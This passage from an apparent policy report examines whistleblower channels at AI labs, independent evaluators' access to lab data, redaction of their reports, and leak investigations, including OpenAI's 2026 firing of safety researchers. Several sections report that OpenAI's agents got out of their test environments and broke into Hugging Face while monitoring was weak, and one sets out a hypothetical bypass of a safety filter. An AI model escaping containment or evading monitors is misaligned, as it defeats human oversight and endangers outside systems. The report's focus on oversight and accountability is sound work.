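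Peck lost, but specialists had to answer his argument rather than judge his attitude, and other engineers could later read both sides. The procedure is slow, though. The plant kept running for the 14 months his case took, and an AI lab might release several models in that time. A dissenter also has to reveal her identity to propose panel members, so the procedure works best in an organization where people aren't afraid to disagree. A lab could adopt it with a two-week limit and use it for questions such as whether a filter blocks dangerous answers.

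### What the labs offer

The three leading American labs have all published rules for raising concerns, though some address AI safety more directly than others. OpenAI released its Raising Concerns Policy in 2024. Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was revised in October 2024 and includes a procedure for reporting breaches of it. Google's general code of conduct, which includes the instruction "don't be silent," sets out channels that Google DeepMind's staff can use.

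| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives a report | Managers, human resources or legal staff, or a hotline | The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy | Managers, human resources or compliance staff, or a helpline |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, through the hotline | Yes | Yes, through the helpline |
| Access to the board | No guaranteed hearing | A director gets the report if it concerns the officer, who also briefs the board on serious cases | No guaranteed hearing |
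| Deadline for an answer | No fixed number of days | No fixed number of days | No fixed number of days |
| Appeal by the reporter | No separate procedure | No separate procedure | No separate procedure |

Anthropic's channel is the best suited to safety reports because they go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who knows the subject. But the officer also helps decide whether the company can release a model, so an employee who thinks a release is unsafe may be complaining to one of the people who approved it. Complaints about the officer are supposed to go to a director, but this works only if someone recognizes that the complaint is about the officer.

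An outside contractor often answers calls to a general hotline, which helps protect the caller's identity, but the operator should not hear how a model helped someone make a pathogen.

SB 53 fills some of the gaps by requiring "large frontier developers" to provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports. The process must be open to covered employees who believe in good faith that they have found a danger or violation of the kind SB 53 lets them report outside the company. Large frontier developers are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All three labs easily pass the revenue test, and their latest models very probably pass the computing test.

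Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. This makes it harder for directors to claim later that they were not told.

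SB 53 doesn't require the company to finish an investigation by any date, give reasons for its decision, or hear an appeal, so a company could send "we are still looking into it" every month for a year. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that an employee can use the channel if she acts in good faith, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported worry may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company works out who she is and punishes her. A company can close that gap by promising not to punish anyone for a good-faith report.

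### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times, which viewed the messages, reported this on September 29, 2026. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the story. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

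Twenty House Democrats raised the warnings in a letter to Sam Altman on October 29. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter, dated August 31, hadn't mentioned the warnings. Also on October 29, OpenAI said it had replayed the events leading up to the breach with its new monitoring systems, and that in the replay they raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach.

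That replay is the best evidence that the employees had identified the right problem. It doesn't prove that acting on their emails would have prevented the breach, because engineers who build a monitor after an accident know what to look for. According to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), the company's own technical report, published in August, showed that it had also failed to act on several later signs that models were getting out of their test environments.

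The emails reached executives who had the power to fix the problem, but who were also responsible for the launch date and could settle the matter with a reply. According to the published account, nobody outside that group had to review their answer.

The reporting channel that SB 53 requires was probably available by then, since the law took effect in January 2026. If the employees had used it, the company would have had to send them monthly updates and brief its directors every quarter. But an email to an executive may not count as a report through that channel, and few people choose a formal process when they can write to the boss. A lab should therefore tell executives to forward any written safety warning to the channel.

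### From the report to the answer

A better channel can combine the intelligence agencies' deadlines with the NRC's technical review. Suppose a manager decides on March 5 to launch a model on March 20, and a tester reports the invented memo on March 6. The intelligence procedure allows 21 days before a complaint reaches Congress, which would take it to March 27, a week after the launch. SB 53's first monthly update might arrive even later, in early April.

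The reporting channel starts with secure intake. The tester should be able to file her report on a monitored internal system that hides her name from managers and from the staff who run it. She can cite the restricted file's number instead of describing its contents, as she would in a letter to an official. If she would rather call a hotline, the operator can take down only the file number. The system should give her a case number and a private mailbox so that the lab has a way to send her monthly updates.

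Anonymity has limits in a compartment. If only two reviewers can open a file, a report that quotes it has two possible authors. The person who receives the report can disguise it by ordering an audit of ten restricted files, including the one it concerns. But the lab shouldn't promise anonymity it can't provide, and protection from retaliation matters more when few people have access.

The recipient of disclosures should be cleared to read every hazardous file and shouldn't report to anyone responsible for launches. One of the cross-project safety reviewers could do the job, with a deputy to handle complaints about that reviewer. Only the board's independent directors should be able to hire or dismiss them, and the directors should record their reasons. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds because directors can be as eager for a launch as managers are, but it at least prevents the manager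 who decided to launch from choosing who judges the complaint.

Each stage then needs a deadline that depends on the danger. For a model about to launch, the timetable might look like this.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 6 | The tester files her report |
| March 7 | The recipient confirms receipt and makes sure nobody can delete the file |
| March 13 | The tester gets a written answer |
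| March 15 | Last day for her to appeal to a committee of independent directors |
| March 17 | The committee decides |
| March 20 | The launch goes ahead only if the lab has met each deadline |

Under the last row, a late investigation delays the launch, which gives the people who want to launch a reason to want it finished on time. Without that rule, they could simply wait. One stubborn employee could use the rule to hold up a product worth billions of dollars, so the recipient should be able to reject a report within two days if it identifies no specific danger or broken rule, or only repeats a concern the lab has already answered. A serious report might still delay the launch by a few days if the investigation runs late, but that seems reasonable given that the manager in the memo was about to exceed the company's own limit.

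The written answer matters because people are more careful when they have to sign their reasons. It should go through the secure system, since it may contain secrets of its own. A good one could be quite short:

> You correctly reported that the model scored above the limit in our published safety framework. It scored 61%, and the limit is 50%. I have put the launch on hold. It can go ahead only if the new filter passes a test run by two people who did not build it, and I will send you their result. If you think this is not enough, you can appeal to the directors' committee by March 15. You do not have to appeal, or tell us, before you contact a government agency.

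The tester can check every claim in it. "We take safety seriously and have looked into your concerns" gives her nothing to check.

If the answer is inadequate, she needs a route to government. She should already have the lab's list of officials who can receive hazardous details, and she shouldn't need anyone's permission to contact them. The Gabbard case shows what can happen when the accused person's office controls the last step. She must also be free to skip the internal channel, because SB 53 protects her if she goes straight to the Attorney General.

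A government route also addresses much of Joshua Achiam's worry about letting safety staff decide when to reveal confidential information. The employee still decides whether the company's answer is good enough, but if she is wrong, she has revealed a secret to an official with a secure room rather than to the public.

The government may not do much with a report. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken a law, and that no federal agency has clear authority over catastrophic AI risks. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) argues that under voluntary rules a company shares only what it wants. That is a good reason not to let the company decide which reports go outside, even if the officials who receive them have limited powers.

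### Signs that the channel isn't working

A lab should record how many days it took to answer each report and how often it missed a deadline. A year after people use the channel under their own names, the lab should compare them with similar colleagues by counting how many in each group have left, received a worse performance rating, or lost access to a project. If four in ten of the people who reported have lost access, compared with one in ten of their colleagues, the board should ask why before it accepts that each removal was routine.

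After every serious incident, investigators should search for earlier warnings, including in ordinary emails and chats. If they find warnings that never entered the reporting channel, staff either didn't know about the channel or didn't think it was worth using. A year with no reports is a bad sign in a company with hundreds of safety staff and new models every few months.

The contracts can also be flawed. In August 2026, 13 years after Snowden's disclosures, an inspector general found that the NSA's non-disclosure agreements lacked the required language about whistleblower rights (Wagner, 2026, *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions*). If the NSA can leave out that language after Snowden, a young company can too, so someone should check the contracts every year.

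There is little public survey evidence on whether AI lab staff know about their reporting channels or trust them. Surveys of government employees suggest what to ask them. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, surveyed federal workers in 1992 and 2010. Both times, about a third of those who believed they had been identified as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or threats. The rate barely changed even though Congress strengthened the whistleblower law between the two surveys.

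A lab could have an outside firm ask its safety staff each year who would receive a report about a dangerous model, whether they would use the channel, and whether they have ever kept a serious concern to themselves. The lab should publish the results by team size, but not for teams so small that the answers would identify people. The last question is the most useful, because unreported concerns won't appear in any of the lab's other figures.

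## Sharing information with outside evaluators

Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2." In a private version, Anthropic expressed less certainty. It gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly be more than 2. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR suggested it would have been more informative to call the result roughly two.

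Since 1.97 is less than 2, the public sentence was true of that indicator. But it understated the acceleration, and people who had only the public report couldn't have known that. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

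### What an evaluator has to see

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR described what independent investigators need to explain why an AI agent misbehaved. The Decoder reported that they should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. For a deeper inquiry, METR would also like to remove parts of the training data and see how the behavior changes. Even an honest written summary allows none of this, because it contains only what its author thought to look for.

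Interviews can mislead too. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR concluded that the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, since staff may set up an experiment in an afternoon but still have to wait for a training run. METR needed the company's records to distinguish faster individual work from faster model improvement.

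Access is of little use to evaluators who can't interpret what they find. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also asks for independence, which rules out evaluators who own its shares (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Independence is hard to maintain in a small field. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

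### Terms of an access agreement

The agreement should list the models, dates and questions the evaluator may examine, and require the published report to mention any of these that the lab later withdraws. It should also let the evaluator return to check the lab's fixes. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents, and OpenAI says it has patched the gaps that affected live systems. METR hasn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

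The evaluator should choose whom to interview, including people who disagreed with a launch, and managers should not attend the interviews. Since SB 53 doesn't protect reports to outside evaluators, the lab should promise in writing not to punish anyone for an honest answer.

Staff also need to know how they may communicate with the evaluator. According to the Associated Press, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired in October said they were told the problem was how they communicated with METR. An agreement can prevent that kind of dispute by naming a shared workspace for documents, an approved messaging system, and a person who can quickly decide whether a file may be shared through them.

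An evaluator's security duties should match the sensitivity of the material it receives. In February METR (2026) described its own security measures, which include tests and audits at least once a year, periodic reviews of who has access, and automatic escalation of any alert left unresolved for 12 hours. For the most sensitive files, the lab can provide the computers and office space, as Anthropic did for six METR staff in October, so that the evaluator keeps no copy that it could lose.

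Anthropic's right to redact METR's work has varied between arrangements. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. For METR's study of research acceleration, Anthropic could redact only non-public information. That covers nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a lab, but not the evaluator's opinion. Under the arrangement announced in October, Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. It can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

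The evaluator should also insist on the right to say that something is missing. METR puts a standard statement about redactions near the top of its reports, and readers who are used to it will notice when it changes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Such a statement rarely risks revealing a secret, although METR has found that some redactions are hard to describe without hinting at what they cover.

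### Research acceleration at Anthropic

METR's largest test of such an agreement began on August 12, 2026. Over eleven weeks, its staff did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't request or receive access to the models themselves. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's AI for the work.

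Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and gradable results. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

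The public evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and when it included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4.

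METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's pace about doubled, based partly on evidence the public can't see. From the published figures alone, Anthropic might have barely accelerated or nearly tripled its pace. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR did publish a table describing what it could and couldn't discuss.

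Anthropic's stated reason was that the removed passages were confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers." This reason is partly commercial, but it also concerns safety if faster progress is dangerous, as Anthropic's chief executive argued in September when he called for the industry to slow down. A lab that gives both reasons should say which applies to each passage, because they justify different restrictions. It can share both a forecast that is only commercially sensitive and a dangerous training method with government officials in confidence, but fewer officials should see the training method.

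The redactions were more harmful here than they would have been in a simpler study. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure about it. Readers can reasonably take an expert's word for a measurement, but other experts would want to debate how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

The assessment may still have changed what the public knows about Anthropic. Five days after METR published it, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

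### The Hugging Face inquiry

METR had worked under similar redaction terms at OpenAI in the summer, with a very different result. OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigate how its agents had behaved during the Hugging Face breach. The original plan was for two days on site. The investigators raised questions in their first report about how OpenAI had assembled the data and pointed out gaps in their second, so OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. The report would have been weaker if the agreement had allowed only one visit.

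| | OpenAI: Hugging Face breach | Anthropic: research acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on the premises, July 29 to August 16 | Eleven weeks, August 12 to October 29 |
| Main evidence | About 1,300 transcripts; over 70,000 messages and files that agents sent | About 15 interviews; internal data on models and research |
| Limits on scope | OpenAI chose the dates; its own investigation and planned fixes were excluded | Anthropic could decline requests, and dropped one planned check |
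| What the lab could redact | Any non-public information | Any non-public information |
| Effect on the public report | Little important evidence missing, beyond what METR noted | Most of the key evidence missing |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the private report quoted the agents' written reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. Readers lost some exact wording but could still follow the argument, because the confidential information was mostly incidental to it. At Anthropic, METR was asking how quickly the company was improving its methods, so the confidential information was the evidence.

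In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR also admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in after future incidents, and that this concern affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. But an evaluator that needs a company's permission to return has a reason to be polite, including when it describes the company's cooperation.

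### Companies still choose what outsiders see

At both labs, METR drew its own conclusions from evidence to which the company controlled access. Anthropic withdrew a check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The check was already under way, but METR had not yet reached any conclusion. The public knows about the withdrawal only because METR disclosed it.

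In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves.) He also suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to request unpublished material related to METR's report on the company. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf on December 4, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating other developers. White accepted that withholding the material makes METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026), under the same title, replied that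 day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

Byrne has the stronger argument. Anthropic has a good reason not to publish the material, but that reason doesn't explain why a legislature can't read it in private. The company could fairly reply that a committee of politicians isn't equipped to protect training methods, but then it should propose someone who can review the material securely.

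### The White House Accord

Outside audits may soon be normal for the largest companies. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence." According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

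Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Companies may sign their first audit contracts a month before those standards exist, so a sensible auditor would insist on a clause that reopens the terms in February.

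Sam Altman has also supported "employee-like access," Anthropic's phrase for METR's new arrangement. METR's summer visits to OpenAI gave it much less access than that, since its investigators came by invitation and studied dates the company had chosen.

A deeper worry is that nobody yet knows what an AI auditor should check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that talk of auditing is premature. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardized safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. In her view, safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgments they can't inspect. If she's right, an auditor's private approval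 is less useful than a flawed study that other researchers can examine and criticize.

### The security case against wide access

Evaluators are attractive targets because they know things that labs hide from each other. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither attack reached sensitive information, but it considered both near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

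Having evaluators work on the lab's own computers removes much of this risk, but the evaluators themselves could still leak information. At the invented 0.1% yearly risk per person used earlier, six evaluators add about 0.6 percentage points to the yearly chance of a leak. That seems a small risk to accept for an independent check. This estimate doesn't account for the same evaluator working with several rival companies, as METR does. Someone who has learned one lab's training method might unintentionally reveal it at the next, perhaps just by asking an unusually well-informed question.

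A lab can reasonably limit which evaluators see its training methods and ask those evaluators not to study the same subject at a competitor for some months. It has a weaker case for withholding safety tests and incident records from evaluators, because these would help a competitor less.

### One redaction, worked through

Suppose an outside evaluator tests the new filter on the model in the invented memo, and finds a way around it that also works on models the lab already sells. The lab is right to keep the method out of the public report. A careless redaction would leave "We tested the filter and shared our findings with the lab," which tells the public nothing. A better one might read:

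> We got past the new filter in 46 of 50 attempts. *The lab removed three sentences here describing our method, which a reader could use against models now on sale. We will publish them once the lab has fixed the flaw.* We are about 90% confident that the filter would not stop a determined beginner. The removed sentences are important evidence for this conclusion.

The public learns the result, how sure the evaluator is, and why there is a gap. It can't tell whether the missing sentences really support the conclusion. A second reviewer could check, provided she is cleared to read hazardous files, works for neither the lab nor the evaluator, and doesn't depend on the lab for her next project. The order in which she reads the two versions matters, because she can't forget the secret once she has seen it:

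1. She reads the redacted version and writes down what she concludes and how confident she is.
2. She reads the full version and does the same again.
3. If her conclusion or confidence has changed noticeably, she asks for a harmless sentence that would correct the public's impression.
4. She checks that the removed words could do the harm the lab named, and that removing fewer of them wouldn't be enough.
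5. She publishes a short statement of what she found, including any request the lab refused.

Suppose a reader's confidence in the evaluation is 90% after she reads the redacted report but falls to 50% after she reads the removed sentences, because they show that the evaluator used a tester's account that skips one of the lab's ordinary checks. The redaction has hidden a weakness in the evaluator's work. Adding "We used a tester's account, which skips one check that customers face" would fix the problem without revealing the method.

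Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also drew on an unredacted report and covered the redactions in the public version. But a company can also leave out evidence without marking the omission. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, there were no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted it to comment on, although the report relied heavily on non-public evidence. METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. An outside reviewer should therefore ask for the underlying evidence as well as the redacted passages.

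The November assessment needs such a reviewer more than those reports did, because METR both wrote it and is the outside body vouching for the redacted material. METR also acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on the safety and security of its models, could read the full text and tell Byrne's committee whether the redacted evidence supports a factor of two. Since much of that evidence is ambiguous, the institute might reach a different figure from METR's. The committee would then have two estimates to compare, and Anthropic's methods would remain secret.

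## Investigating a suspected leak

Suppose a newspaper reports that the lab in the invented memo launched a model that had scored above the company's own limit, and that four of the safety team's nine posts are empty. The article names no source. The head of security wants to know who talked, and so does the manager who approved the launch. The manager's interest is a good reason for the lab to write its rules for investigations before it needs them.

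### Before looking for a culprit

The investigator should first write down exactly what was disclosed. In this case, only the fact about the score was on the lab's list of secrets. Staff were free to tell a journalist about the vacancies, and asking them who did so could break labor law, because the question implies that talking about staffing is an offense. The investigator should also check whether the information was already public or an outsider could have worked it out.

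Next, she should preserve the evidence, including access logs, emails and the confidentiality policy as it stood on the day of the disclosure. Companies often tighten their rules after a leak, and an investigator can easily judge earlier conduct by the new version. She should be just as careful to preserve records that could clear someone, such as a manager's message telling a researcher to give an evaluator whatever it needs.

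The investigator should then ask whether the disclosure was authorized or protected. A lab's contact person for an outside evaluator may share confidential material every week as part of the job. An employee who took a confidential score to the state Attorney General may have made a protected report, and in that case the lab should stop trying to identify her.

Even an honest mistake at this stage can make an employer liable. In *NLRB v. Burnup & Sims* (1964), a company fired two employees who were trying to organize a union because a co-worker had falsely told managers that they talked of using dynamite. The Supreme Court held that an employer breaks the law if it fires someone for misconduct during protected activity and the misconduct never happened, even if the employer honestly believed it had.

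### Personal phones

The search should start with the lab's own computers and logs, and cover only the relevant file and dates. A personal phone holds messages to doctors, lawyers and perhaps a regulator, so it should come last.

Section 980 of the California Labor Code, in force since 2013, restricts employers' access to employees' "personal social media," which it defines broadly enough to include text messages, instant messages and email. An employer may not ask an employee to disclose the password to such an account, open it in the employer's presence, or divulge its contents.

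The section has an exception for investigations. An employer can still ask an employee to divulge material it reasonably believes is relevant to an allegation of misconduct or lawbreaking, as long as it uses the material only to investigate that allegation or in a related proceeding.

This exception covers requests to divulge material, but it doesn't mention passwords or opening an account while the employer watches. On a strict reading, a lab can ask an engineer for particular messages but can't ask her to scroll through her chats in front of security staff. The lab could argue that showing messages on a screen is one way of divulging them. Employers can't punish someone for refusing an unlawful request, but enforcement is uncertain because the act that created section 980 doesn't oblige the state's Labor Commissioner to investigate violations.

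A lab can avoid a dispute with an employee by asking her in writing for only the messages she exchanged with one named person, between two dates, about one subject. She or her lawyer could pick out those messages, or a neutral examiner could if the lab doesn't trust her to do it. Investigators should not see her messages to a lawyer or a government agency.

Many people set their messaging apps to auto-delete messages for ordinary privacy, so using this setting proves little by itself. But if the lab requires staff to keep records of work conversations, using it for those conversations breaks that rule, even if the messages were harmless.

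### Who investigates, and how much secrecy they can demand

Managers whom the suspect has criticized should take no part in the investigation. In the example, the manager who approved the launch should not choose the questions, read the messages or set the penalty. An outside law firm is an improvement only if people other than those managers, such as the board's independent directors, hire it. Whoever finds the facts should not also decide what to do about them.

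Investigators usually want witnesses to keep quiet so that they don't compare stories. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) has repeatedly changed its rule on when employers can require this. In 2015 it required employers to justify secrecy case by case. In *Apogee Retail* (2019) it held that employers could generally impose secrecy while an investigation was open. *Stericycle* removed that blanket approval in 2023, so an employer must now be ready to show that a narrower rule would not be enough. An October 2026 proposal has reopened the question, and *Apogee*'s approach could return if the Board overrules *Stericycle*.

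Under any of these rules, a lab is fairly safe if it asks witnesses not to discuss the investigator's questions for ten days and explains why. The request should say that witnesses can still talk to a lawyer, a union or a government agency, since the SEC penalized KBR for a secrecy agreement that had no such exception.

### Hearing, penalty and reasons

The employee should receive the accusation in writing, see the evidence unless it is too hazardous for her to read, and have a few days to answer. She may be the only person who remembers that a manager gave her permission to share the information.

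American law rarely requires a private employer to tell an employee what they are suspected of and let them respond. In *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998), the California Supreme Court said that a proper investigation includes both steps, but the case concerned an employee whose contract allowed dismissal only for good cause, and most lab staff have no such contract. Unionized employees can bring a representative to an interview that might lead to discipline, but the NLRB doesn't currently extend that right to workplaces without a union.

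The penalty should match those the lab imposed in similar cases. If an engineer received a warning for copying source code to a personal account, the lab needs a good reason to fire a safety researcher for discussing a model's design with an outside expert. Greater harm, deliberate concealment or an earlier warning could be a good reason, but her opinions about the launch could not.

Finally, the lab should give her written reasons that identify the information, the rule, the evidence and the grounds for the penalty. While writing them, the lab may find that it can't identify one or more of these.

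### The OpenAI dismissals of 2026

On September 1, 2026, the news site The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. The technique reportedly improves the model's performance but makes its reasoning less visible. AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people check it for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and set out to find the source, according to Free Press Journal.

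OpenAI came to suspect three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had been arguing inside the company for keeping AI systems' workings visible and letting outsiders examine them, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article.

The work Korbak, Wang and Balesni did made them obvious people to ask about. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their open letter to the company's oversight bodies, describes their jobs. Korbak had studied why Astra-class models' reasoning had become harder to monitor, and was METR's technical contact during its inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. Balesni worked on testing models for misalignment and took part in OpenAI's own investigation of the breach. Wang co-led the program on safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe)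 and coined the term "pacing," which a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees made popular.

In September, OpenAI's security team reportedly called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Constantin reports that OpenAI found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with him, while Free Press Journal says only "some of them" had such chats.

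The exact date of the dismissals is uncertain. Free Press Journal gives October 1, but that may be the date of the news rather than the firing, since the Wall Street Journal broke the story that day. OpenAI's statement on Friday, October 9, says only "last week," according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), and the researchers' letter uses the same phrase. The company's first statement was public by 11:04 a.m. San Francisco time on October 1, according to the timestamp on CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). OpenAI therefore fired the researchers between Monday, September 28, and that Thursday morning.

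### Three accounts and one company statement

Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. The researchers' letter says that he believed he was following company policy and that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time."

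According to Koch and two co-authors, who are critics of OpenAI, Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. The letter says that board members and executives supported his work on keeping models monitorable, that he kept his managers informed, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

Wang, whose account does not involve evaluators, says OpenAI told her it was firing her for reading an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it. She also says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

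OpenAI said its decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out." According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the company described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, but did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three fired researchers had violated. An internal memo praised their contributions to safety. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company also said it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors.

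| Claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| OpenAI fired the three after an internal investigation | Agreed |
| They had contributed to safety work and challenged the company's ideas | Agreed |
| Security staff asked them to unlock their phones and show Signal chats | Reported by the Wall Street Journal |
| Chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages | Reported |
| One of the three was The Information's source | The three deny it; OpenAI's published statements don't accuse them of it |
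| They broke clear rules on sensitive information | Disputed |
| OpenAI fired them for their safety work | Disputed |

The researchers also say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak's job probably involved giving METR confidential material, so they presumably mean they never shared it without permission. If so, the dispute is partly about what OpenAI had permitted them to share.

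OpenAI may have decent reasons for saying so little in public. Employers often keep personnel matters private, partly out of fairness to the person and partly because anything they say could come up in a lawsuit. But if Korbak's account is right, those concerns don't explain why OpenAI didn't give him its reasons in writing.

Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman on October 29 about the "apparent whistleblowers." According to Constantin, they sent 11 sets of questions and requested answers by November 13. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a firing offense. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. Finally, they asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information.

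The letter was a request rather than a subpoena, so OpenAI had no legal duty to answer it. A full answer to the first question would be more useful than another general statement from either side. The researchers still have until about the end of March 2027 to file a charge with the NLRB, and longer to sue under California's general whistleblower statute.

### Aschenbrenner's account

The 2026 case resembles one from April 2024, when OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. According to Silicon UK, the dismissals followed an internal investigation, and it was not clear what information the two were accused of leaking.

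Most of what the public knows about Aschenbrenner's dismissal comes from him. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarizes an interview he gave that June, and adds that OpenAI didn't respond to a request for comment.

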